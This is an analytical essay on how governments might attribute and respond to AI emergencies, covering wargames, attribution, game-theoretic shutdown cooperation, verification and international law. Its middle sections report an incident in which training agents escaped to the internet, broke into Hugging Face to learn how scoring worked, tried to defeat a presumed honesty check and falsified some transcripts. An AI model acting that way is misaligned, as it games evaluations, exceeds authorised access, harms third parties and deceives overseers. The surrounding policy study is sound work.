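The players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. This is a problem for those who want to investigate first, because it suggests that a lack of evidence might make leaders bolder.

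The players thought some measures were right whoever was responsible for the attack, and called these "no-regret" options. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attack might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Most of these measures amount to limited containment, though a rival could mistake stronger military communications for preparation for war.

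In the second turn, the players learned that nobody was controlling the agents, which had by then begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. Players in every run wanted to fight back, with options ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also thought cooperation with China would be vital, and wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for such an emergency.

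They asked for better ways to find out who owned a set of agents and whether an attack was deliberate. They also wanted options for deterring China and other states from exploiting the crisis. The United States might therefore have to warn China against exploiting the crisis while asking for its help, which would be easier through a channel both governments had already used.

The exercise has limits besides its all-American roles. Smith and colleagues drew their findings from notes of the discussions and do not report how many players favoured each response. They also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs.

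RAND chose to concentrate on loss of control and scripted the second turn accordingly, so in every run the players learned after a week that nobody was controlling the agents. No group had to act on disputed evidence for a month, and none learned that China was responsible. The exercise therefore shows that these players thought attribution was crucial, but it does not show how they would have behaved if it had remained uncertain.

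### Two leaders with the same evidence

Leaders might see the same evidence and still choose incompatible responses. Suppose an emergency has only two possible causes, a state attack or agents that no one controls. Leader A initially gives a state attack a 70 per cent probability, while Leader B gives it 30 per cent. Investigators then find logs that are 1.5 times as likely to exist if no one controls the agents as if a state attacked.

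To update their beliefs, the leaders divide their odds on a state attack by 1.5. A's odds were 70 to 30, or about 2.33. They fall to about 1.56, which is a probability of 61 per cent. B's odds fall from about 0.43 to 0.29, which is a probability of 22 per cent.

If mobilising against an innocent state would do as much harm as cooperating with a guilty one, each leader should mobilise if he or she judges a state attack more likely than not, and cooperate otherwise. A therefore mobilises and B cooperates, although both have reasoned correctly and become less suspicious. A would cooperate only if the evidence were more than 2.33 times as likely without state control as with it.

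With more evidence, the leaders might agree. A second independent finding of the same strength would raise the combined ratio to 2.25 and lower A's estimate to 51 per cent, leaving A just willing to mobilise. A third would raise the ratio to about 3.4 and lower A's estimate to 41 per cent. The findings must be independent, because three reports based on logs from one server could all be wrong for the same reason.

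The leaders may also disagree about how strong the evidence is. The ratio of 1.5 could mean that investigators would find such logs in 60 per cent of cases where no one was in control and in 40 per cent of state attacks. If A thinks a competent attacker would forge the logs, A may put the figure for state attacks at 60 per cent too. The ratio is then 1, and A stays at 70 per cent however many similar logs the investigators produce. To change A's mind, they would have to find something that a state could not easily fake.

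The decision also depends on the assumption of equal losses. If cooperating with a guilty state would do four times as much harm as mobilising against an innocent one, a leader should mobilise whenever the probability of a state attack is above 20 per cent. B would then mobilise at 22 per cent, despite thinking the other state is probably innocent. The leader of a small country next to a powerful rival might well see the losses this way.

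### How OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the agents

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how long technical attribution can take even when everyone cooperates. OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, traces the events to May. Agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another on a server meant to supply them with software packages. By 26 May some of them had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time one of OpenAI's teams noticed the notes and the forbidden connections.

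On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. When heavy use by the agents made the server unavailable on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, took the server offline and closed the holes it found. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents found another way out the next day.

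| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet and find 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the break-in affected its own data |
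| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies match their evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model powered the system, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim, unaware that the attack had come from its own computers.

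The companies connected the break-in to OpenAI on 20 July, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials that OpenAI had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and an account at a third company that the agents had used to store their files.

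The server's name alone would have been weak evidence, because attackers often work through machines they have hijacked. These agents ran some of the attack from a hijacked application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and collected information through a public website that takes screenshots. An investigator who traced the traffic could easily have arrived at one of these bystanders.

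The companies' first public accounts also differed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's August report includes both routes. The difference probably reflected what each company could see, but two hostile governments might have taken such a difference between their own accounts as a sign that one of them was lying.

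### What the agents were trying to do

The evidence about motive came later and required much closer access. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. One of the three was on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The researchers obtained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

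About 1,200 agents took part in the exchange, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They worked out how to produce the "flags", the data meant to prove they had succeeded, but believed the scoring system would also check whether they had got them honestly, and they tried to defeat that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built one. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

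Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, and METR found that the agents joined in despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the Hindustan Times, traces their conduct to the assignment, saying that people asked the agents to do well in an exam and the agents decided to steal information that would help. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account of the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". None of these descriptions fits the usual idea of an attacker who wants to hurt the victim.

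METR's evidence has weaknesses. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified material, though METR saw only small-scale changes. The researchers had too much material to analyse themselves, so they left much of the work to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

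### If the victim had been a rival state's ministry

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he strongly believed the company had no malicious intent. A government would have had more reason for suspicion if the agents had looked for the answers in its defence ministry.

The ministry might not have disclosed the intrusion. Even then, OpenAI could have found the ministry's credentials among the agents' files, because its alert on 19 July concerned its own systems. But it would probably have called its lawyers and the US government before a rival country's security service. US officials would then have had to decide whether to admit that an American company had broken into the ministry. A prompt admission would have been more believable than one made after the ministry had traced the attack, but it would also have revealed how much the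 attackers had seen.

The ministry's evidence would have looked much like evidence of an American intelligence operation. Its investigators would have found the name of an American company's server, several previously unknown software flaws, and hundreds of participants sharing tools and dividing up the work. OpenAI itself wrote that the agents' behavior resembled coordinated attacks by traditional attackers. The true explanation, that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, could have sounded like a poor excuse.

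OpenAI could have offered the ministry the agents' messages, which are good evidence of the real motive because 70,000 messages and files about a scoring system would be laborious to invent. But OpenAI was the suspect and had the right to remove parts, and the ministry would have known that agents had falsified some of the transcripts. A minister who began with Leader A's suspicions might have given the messages very little weight. Investigators from a country that both sides trusted could have helped, if OpenAI had let them see the unredacted material.

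The earlier warnings would have been even harder to explain. A rival could point out that an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in May and that staff let a test continue in June. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. The ministry might reply that somebody had known enough to stop the agents. Even if it accepted that the break-in was unintended, it could accuse OpenAI of recklessness and the US government of failing to supervise the company.

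A break-in like this would probably not have led to war. Nobody died, and governments spy on one another constantly without going to war over it. A public accusation, sanctions or a retaliatory break-in would have been more likely. The danger would have been much greater if agents had shut down a power grid while trying to score well on a test, because the victims could not easily have waited nine days for an explanation, and might not have believed it.

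### The November ground stop

On 13 November 2026, unstable radar and communications forced the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt most flights nationwide, and the United States had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. The trouble began at about 3.30 pm Eastern Time and affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Flights resumed at 8.15 pm. Microsoft had suffered a large outage the day before, which made a coordinated attack easier to imagine.

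Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin first said there was no indication of an attack but did not rule one out (Rediff, *No threat behind grounding of flights*, 2026). He also saw no reason to connect the Microsoft outage to the grounding. That evening he went further, saying officials had seen "zero evidence this is a cyber attack" (Rose, Kim and Chappell, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*, 2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy could not yet explain why the system had become overloaded.

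US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had consulted the FBI director and the defence secretary about a possible foreign cyberattack, according to Stempler's *Sean Duffy says 'incompetence' or 'faulty router' behind FAA's nationwide ground stop*. Asked on 14 November whether a foreign nation had attacked the network, he answered, "we don't believe so". ANI's *"Don't believe so": US Transportation Secy rules out cyberattack in FAA outage* reported that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, saw no evidence that AI was involved but said the precise cause was still unknown.

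On 1 December Bedford told Congress that a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had forced through the installation of a new router on a fibre-optic line with a flaw, setting off a flood of messages across the network. The contractor, L3Harris, instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, according to the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

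Officials told the public within hours that they had "zero evidence" of an attack, but needed 18 days to explain the failure in detail. They were right, though on the first evening the phrase meant only that nobody had found any evidence. Engineers had already restored the network by cutting off two sites, so the government could act without a full explanation. Their success also supported the view that the fault was local.

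An AI emergency would be harder to judge. The FAA's fault was in its own network, nobody was trying to hide it, and the government did not need a rival's records to find it. If agents running in a rival's data centres had sent the flood of messages, the government would have found it much harder to defend a statement that there was no evidence of an attack, even if the statement was true.

### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

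Governments want better attribution partly to deter attacks, but more information does not always help. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Alexander Wolitzky and the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, models a defender that several countries might attack. The defender gets an imperfect signal of whether an attack has happened and who is responsible, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty.

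"Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution" (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) finds that when one country becomes more likely to attack, the others do too. The more aggressive country draws more of the suspicion after any attack, so the others have less reason to fear retaliation.

In a hypothetical example, countries X and Y attack equally often, and evidence pointing to Y is three times as likely to appear if Y attacked as if X did. After seeing such evidence, the victim is 75 per cent sure that Y did it. If X becomes three times as aggressive, the same evidence leaves the victim only 50 per cent sure. A victim that retaliates only when it is at least 65 per cent sure would no longer retaliate against Y, so Y could attack more freely.

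Runaway agents could have a similar effect. Suppose again that X and Y are equally aggressive, but that accidents are as common as attacks by either of them and leave the same traces as attacks by X. Evidence pointing to Y would then make the victim only 60 per cent sure that Y attacked, which is again too unsure to retaliate. Frequent accidents could therefore protect real attackers from retaliation, even if no government used an accident as an excuse.

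Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky found that a defender strengthens deterrence by reducing false alarms. An accident that looks like an attack is close to a false alarm in their sense. Governments therefore have a reason to invest in recognising accidents, even if that doesn't help them tell one hostile state from another. They also have a reason to want AI companies to report their own accidents quickly, because each report removes a false suspicion.

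A victim can also weaken deterrence by seeking too much certainty before it retaliates. Suppose it is 70 per cent sure that Y is guilty and is ready to retaliate, but first orders another test, which is equally likely to raise its confidence to 90 per cent or lower it to 50. It will now retaliate only if its confidence rises. An innocent Y would then avoid retaliation in 83 per cent of cases, but a guilty Y would also avoid it in 36 per cent. The victim is less likely to retaliate against an innocent Y, but Y has less reason to fear the consequences of attacking.

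A victim could commit in advance to retaliating on weaker evidence. In the model, being able to commit this way improves deterrence, but the victim should not always promise more retaliation after every kind of signal. A state that expects to be punished almost as often when it is innocent as when it is guilty gains little by staying innocent.

The model is about governments that choose whether to attack, and threats of this kind would not deter agents that nobody controls. In an AI emergency, the further test might well be worth the loss in deterrence, because it could spare the country whose help the victim needed to shut the agents down.

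## Whether governments would act together

Suppose that by the third day every government accepts that nobody controls the agents and no state released them. They have no enemy to punish, and all want the agents gone. Each must still decide whether to close its own data centres without knowing what the others will do. A government may refuse because it would gain by keeping its data centres open while others close theirs, or because it is willing to close them but doubts that enough others will.

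### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by staying open whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both shut down. In a stag hunt, each wants to shut down if the other does, and otherwise to stay open. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone.

The table shows one government's gain or loss in an invented example of each game. In both games, a country loses 10 by shutting down. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country's shutdown prevents 8 in damage to each of the two countries. In the stag hunt, each country avoids 20 in damage, but only if both shut down.

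| What the two governments do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both shut down | 6 | 10 |
| This government shuts down alone | −2 | −10 |
| This government stays open and the other shuts down | 8 | 0 |
| Neither shuts down | 0 | 0 |

A sincere promise does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a government that believes the promise still gets 8 by staying open and only 6 by joining. In the stag hunt, a believable promise is enough.

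A global shutdown is closer to a stag hunt if any surviving copy of the agents can reinfect everyone, since a partial shutdown then achieves little. It is closer to a prisoner's dilemma if the damage depends on how many computers the agents hold, because each closure then helps every country a little but only the country that makes it bears the loss. If governments had to close their whole AI industries, a country that stayed open could also take its rivals' customers and get ahead in research. In the stag hunt above, a lead worth more than 10 would make staying open the better choice even for a government that was sure the other would shut down.

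Researchers disagree in a similar way about the race to build advanced AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats such races as prisoner's dilemmas. In a related scenario about autonomous weapons, a defence minister's best outcome is to speed up while the rival keeps to a limit. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma" in the paper's terms, because it is so dangerous that both sides would prefer joint restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

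Much of this disagreement is about whether the winner could control the AI it had built. An AI escape that blacked out two countries would make a lead in AI look less attractive, but perhaps not to a government that blamed a careless foreign company and trusted its own companies.

### How sure each government must be

When a stag hunt has many players and needs all of them, it becomes a weakest-link problem. Let *b* be what a successful shutdown is worth to each government, *c* what taking part costs, and *n* the number of governments that must comply. If a government thinks each of the others will comply with probability *p*, and that they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is *p*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Its expected gain from joining is *p*<sup>*n*−1</sup>*b* − *c*, so joining is worthwhile only if

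*p*<sup>*n*−1</sup> > *c*/*b*.

Suppose each state that shuts down loses half of what success would be worth to it. If two states are involved, each must be more than 50 per cent sure that the other will comply before it joins, but if there are ten, each must be about 93 per cent sure of every other state. A government that was 90 per cent sure of each would see only a 39 per cent chance that all nine would comply, and would stay out. The other governments would expect this and have reason to lower their own estimates.

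States need less trust in one another to join a shutdown that does less harm. If the harm fell to a tenth of the benefit, each of the ten states would need to be only about 77 per cent sure that each of the others would join. Backup systems and narrower closures reduce the harm and therefore make cooperation easier.

Governments watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose a joint announcement by Washington and Beijing has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and the other nine governments would all follow it. The chance that all nine comply is then at least 80 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if each decided independently with an 80 per cent chance of complying. But one prominent refusal might persuade several governments to stay out.

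Planners might design a shutdown that works if any nine of the ten governments comply. If each is 90 per cent likely to comply, this would raise the chance of success from 35 per cent, when all ten are needed, to 74 per cent. But each government's participation would then matter only if exactly one of the others stayed out, and the chance of that is never above 39 per cent, however likely each government is to comply. If the burden of taking part is half as large as the benefit of success, a self-interested government would prefer to stay out. The plan could avoid this by naming the nine states it needs, so that none of them could assume another would take its place.

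### The unilateralist's curse

A strike requires only one government. If ten states could each carry one out, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent.

This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named and analysed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead. In their model, every actor wants what is best for all and no one is biased, but each estimate of the action's value contains a random error, and the action is taken if even one estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of these errors below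 zero, four actors are enough for about a 50 per cent chance that someone takes the action.

The same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can spoil a joint project. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A weakest-link shutdown needs every government to take part, so the one with the lowest opinion of the plan decides whether it happens. If ten governments each judged independently and were right 95 per cent of the time, all ten would join a worthwhile shutdown only about 60 per cent of the time, and at least one would launch a mistaken strike about 40 per cent of the time. A single government could therefore block a shutdown or launch a strike against the judgement of nearly all the others.

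These figures are again calculated as if each government judged independently. If all ten relied on the same intelligence report, a mistaken strike would be less likely, but an error in the report could lead several of them to attack at once.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, and suggest three ways of doing so.

- **Share evidence and reasoning.** This may settle the disagreement, but it takes time, the information may itself be dangerous to share, and well-informed people can still disagree.
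- **Discount one's own judgement.** A leader should ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In one version of their model, a sole decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero, but one of four should act only on an estimate above 1.
- **Defer to the group.** A leader could follow existing laws, accept a majority vote, or act only if a majority would probably agree. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought."

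American microbiologists used a form of deference in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until a conference could agree on safety guidelines the following year. Deference is harder between governments. If no international law applies and each government follows its own, the most permissive country decides for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues also question whether a country that would ignore an unfavourable result should have a vote, and whether people who would suffer the consequences should be denied one.

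Even a modest rule could help. If a state in the invented example could strike only after a second state had independently reached the same conclusion, the chance of a mistaken strike would fall from 40 to about 9 per cent. The rule would also block some justified strikes.

The main objection to deference is that people who defied the majority have often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War though most of his peers would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises their concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that actors who allow for their own fallibility can avoid the curse by acting more cautiously. But a leak is a poor comparison for an attack on a nuclear power, which could kill millions if the judgement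 behind it was wrong.

A leader might have a better reason to discount the inaction of the other nine governments if some of them privately favour a strike but want another government to take the blame. Their inaction would then be weak evidence that the strike is a mistake, and the leader would need to hear their actual assessments.

### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Even governments that want to cooperate may not know how large a shutdown they need. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied a similar problem with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost a large sum.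 Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but they did not have to keep their pledges.

| Threshold | Loss per student if the group fell short | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

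Cooperation collapsed when students did not know the threshold, but not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference. When students knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged, and both failures happened because one student fell far short of a pledge. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. Each expensive chip costs a student €1 and returns €0.05, so buying one fewer saves €0.95. If the group is about to buy just enough chips to be safe, and the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 20, buying one fewer adds a one in 20 chance of losing €15. That is an average loss of €0.75, so the student gains by holding back. If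 the range is 10, the average loss is €1.50 and it is better to buy the chip. The saving equals the average loss at a range of about 15.8. The game is a stag hunt when the range is narrower than that and a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

The results largely fitted the theory. With a threshold between 145 and 155, four of ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of doing so. No group avoided it with a threshold between 140 and 160, or between 135 and 165. The results for a known threshold and for the widest range match those of 2012 and probably come from the same groups, so the new evidence comes from the ranges in between.

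When everyone knows where the danger begins, fear of reaching it can enforce a treaty in place of penalties. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that "nature herself enforces" such an agreement. In an AI emergency, the threshold would be the number of computers that governments must shut down to stop the agents from recovering. The experiments suggest that finding this number could help cooperation more than proving exactly how much harm the agents might do. But even the smallest loss in the experiments was €10, which was well worth avoiding, so they do not show how people would behave if they suspected that the danger was a hoax.

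Governments in a crisis would also learn more as it went on. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people in Australia who played in groups of six. Each began with $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, all its members lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a better estimate.

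| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 70% |

The more precise warning significantly increased contributions in the second half of the game. But its effect on the chance of success was not statistically significant, and there were only ten groups of each kind. Most of the groups that received the warning settled for a total near $120, which left them with about a 50 per cent chance of disaster. They would have been safe if each member had contributed $22 instead of $20, but only 20 per cent of the groups contributed that much.

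This game is closer to an emergency than the earlier ones because new evidence arrived halfway through. Its results suggest that late evidence can still help. But the players always saw what the others had contributed, and the expected threshold stayed the same. In an AI emergency, a government might secretly leave a data centre running, and the agents could spread while leaders talked, so that a shutdown big enough on Monday would be too small by Wednesday. Hurlstone and colleagues say nobody knows whether a threshold that suddenly came closer would spur people into action or cause them to fail under pressure. The experiments are good evidence that an uncertain threshold makes cooperation harder, but their percentages can't be used to predict what governments would do over a few days.

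### Who loses most from a shutdown

The players in these games had equal money and faced equal losses, but some governments would lose far more from a halt than others. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the United States and China see AI as essential to their global power. They describe advanced AI as a prize that could give the winner an unmatched strategic advantage and endanger the loser's existence. These two countries would lose the most from a halt, and a joint shutdown could hardly succeed without them.

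Middle powers such as Britain have so far been cautious about strict rules, even though they share the risks and control few of the systems, which might give them reason to support a shutdown. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that these countries have built their plans for economic growth around AI and fear losing access to American or Chinese technology. Britain promised AI regulation but turned to attracting American investment, and France and Germany lobbied to weaken the European Union's rules for the most general models. In an emergency, a middle power might hesitate to demand the closure of data centres that supplied its own companies, especially if it feared that their owner would restore its services last.

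Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could change these incentives by making inaction more damaging and weakening those who normally block agreements, though they expect the opportunity to be brief. They also warn that governments increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence, so even governments that agreed on who released the agents might disagree on how many computers to shut down.

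In a weakest-link problem, the most reluctant state can stop the plan, so differences in how much states would lose matter greatly. If one of ten states would lose 90 per cent as much by shutting down as success was worth to it, it would need to be about 99 per cent sure that each of the others would shut down too.

The other states could pay a state that would lose from a shutdown to join it. Suppose success is worth 20 to each of ten states, and the shutdown costs nine of them 10 each and the tenth 30. The tenth would lose 10 by joining. If each of the others paid it 2, it would receive 18, and all ten states would gain 8. The compensation could be money, electricity, or guaranteed access to computing power after the emergency. But the tenth state would have a reason to exaggerate its costs, and each of the others would want someone else to pay. Governments could hardly settle all this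 in a few days, so they would need to agree on a formula beforehand.

An experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, suggests that communication can help unequal players cooperate. For the first three rounds, the software forced three poor players to contribute as much as possible and three rich players to contribute nothing. Once the players could choose, the rich still contributed much less. Groups did far better if they could exchange pledges, even non-binding ones, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor trusted them.

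The largest powers could also make a deal first. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note that some countries appear to have used bilateral agreements to encourage less motivated ones. A joint US–Chinese announcement on emissions is a common example. In an AI emergency, such a deal would remove the greatest source of doubt, but smaller states might resist if the two powers had exempted their own industries.

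### The fear of a secret restart

A government that has shut down its data centres must also trust the others not to restart theirs in secret. Governments might plan to close them for a week and then find that cleaning them takes months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI system escapes and copies itself to rented servers, after which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Either country might then suspect the other of continuing development in a hidden facility.

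Restarting AI development becomes more tempting as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that pause development while computing power keeps increasing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frontier where development stopped, and the less time its rival has to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching that frontier takes 12 months of computing when the pause begins, and that available computing power doubles every year. After two years, it would take three months. This growth hardly matters in a week-long emergency shutdown, but it could undermine a halt lasting years.

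Suspicion alone could end the agreement, because each side might resume development if it expected the other to cheat. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a covert project elsewhere against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Verification can reduce this fear by exposing cheating before the cheater benefits. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that two countries can sustain cooperation if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than each gains from cooperating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers what would happen if a country suddenly stopped complying with an agreement that relies on verification. If the others learned of it almost immediately, the country would have perhaps only hours to gain a decisive advantage. The paper concludes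 that verification would probably make an agreement more stable, unless important states believed such a rapid victory was possible.

How hard verification is depends on what governments have promised. During a short shutdown, inspectors might only need to confirm that known data centres were off. In a longer halt, they would also need to know what any computers still running were doing, and perhaps what researchers were working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to check the research but leaves open which research governments should ban. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe AI as an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected that inspectors would have to see economic and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require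 military AI to be visibly different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware. This might help inspectors enter civilian data centres, but runaway agents could be in military ones too.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), based on a series of role-playing games, reports that the best chances of a good outcome came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years, and then agreeing treaties with strong verification. Governments that waited for an emergency would have no time to build that trust.

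### Conditional promises

Even with good verification, a government may fear bearing the losses of a shutdown that fails because another government does not take part. A conditional promise addresses this by committing each government to shut down only if the others do. In the ten-state example, a government that trusted the condition completely would no longer need to be 93 per cent sure of the others, because if one refused, none would have to shut down.

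If every government promises to close its data centres once the others have closed theirs, nobody goes first. Governments could instead deposit signed shutdown orders with a body they all trust, and the orders would take effect at the same hour once the last one had arrived. A government might still disobey its own order. To limit that risk, governments could shut down in ten equal steps and check compliance after each. A government that discovered cheating after the first step would have suffered only about a tenth of the losses from a full shutdown. But between steps, the AI agents could move from the closed computers to those still running, so shutting down in steps would suit systems that spread slowly or networks that governments had already isolated.

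Conditional promises are enough in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty. Suppose a government that shut down would impose a penalty of 3 on one that stayed open, using the table of invented payoffs. Staying open while the other shut down would then bring 5 instead of 8, less than the 6 from shutting down too. If both stayed open, neither would impose the penalty, so the game would become a stag hunt. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that the Montreal Protocol worked this way by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty. Governments could similarly agree to deny AI chips and cloud services to any state that refused a shutdown or restarted in secret. Such a penalty would take months to do harm, so it could influence a decision made in an afternoon only if leaders already believed the others would impose it.

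## What international law allows

If a government refuses to close the data centres running the agents, other governments may want to close them without its permission. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states, and the principle of sovereignty generally forbids a state from exercising its powers on another's territory. A government that acted anyway would need one of five legal grounds.

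| Legal ground | Main conditions | Can it cover force? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The host's government agrees, and the operation stays within what it agreed to | Yes |
| Security Council authorisation | The Council finds a threat to the peace, nine of its 15 members vote in favour and no permanent member vetoes | Yes |
| Countermeasure | The host has breached a duty it owes the victim, and the response is proportionate and temporary | No |
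| Necessity | The act is the only way to meet a grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously impair another state's essential interests | No |
| Self-defence | An armed attack has occurred, and the response is necessary and proportionate | Yes |

Acting with the host country's consent raises the fewest legal difficulties. If the host lets foreign engineers isolate a list of infected machines but forbids them to copy any data, copying it would be unlawful. The consent has to come from the host's government, because a cloud company cannot waive its country's sovereign rights. Governments can also consent in advance, by treaty.

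The Security Council has the widest powers. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter it can require members to interrupt communications, completely or partly, and under Article 42 it can authorise force. It could therefore make a joint shutdown a legal duty for every member. But Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* notes that geopolitical divisions often paralyse the Council, and the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, each have a veto.

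Without the host state's consent or a Security Council resolution, a government would have to show what the host state had done wrong or rely on a legal ground that doesn't require wrongdoing.

### When an AI agent's act counts as a state's

Lawyers would start from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as statements of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

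A private company's conduct is not normally attributable to its government. Exceptions apply if a law empowers the company to do government work, such as running a prison (Article 5), or if the company acts on the government's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). A government also becomes responsible if it adopts the conduct as its own (Article 11), for example by ordering a company to keep its AI agents running after learning that they were attacking another country.

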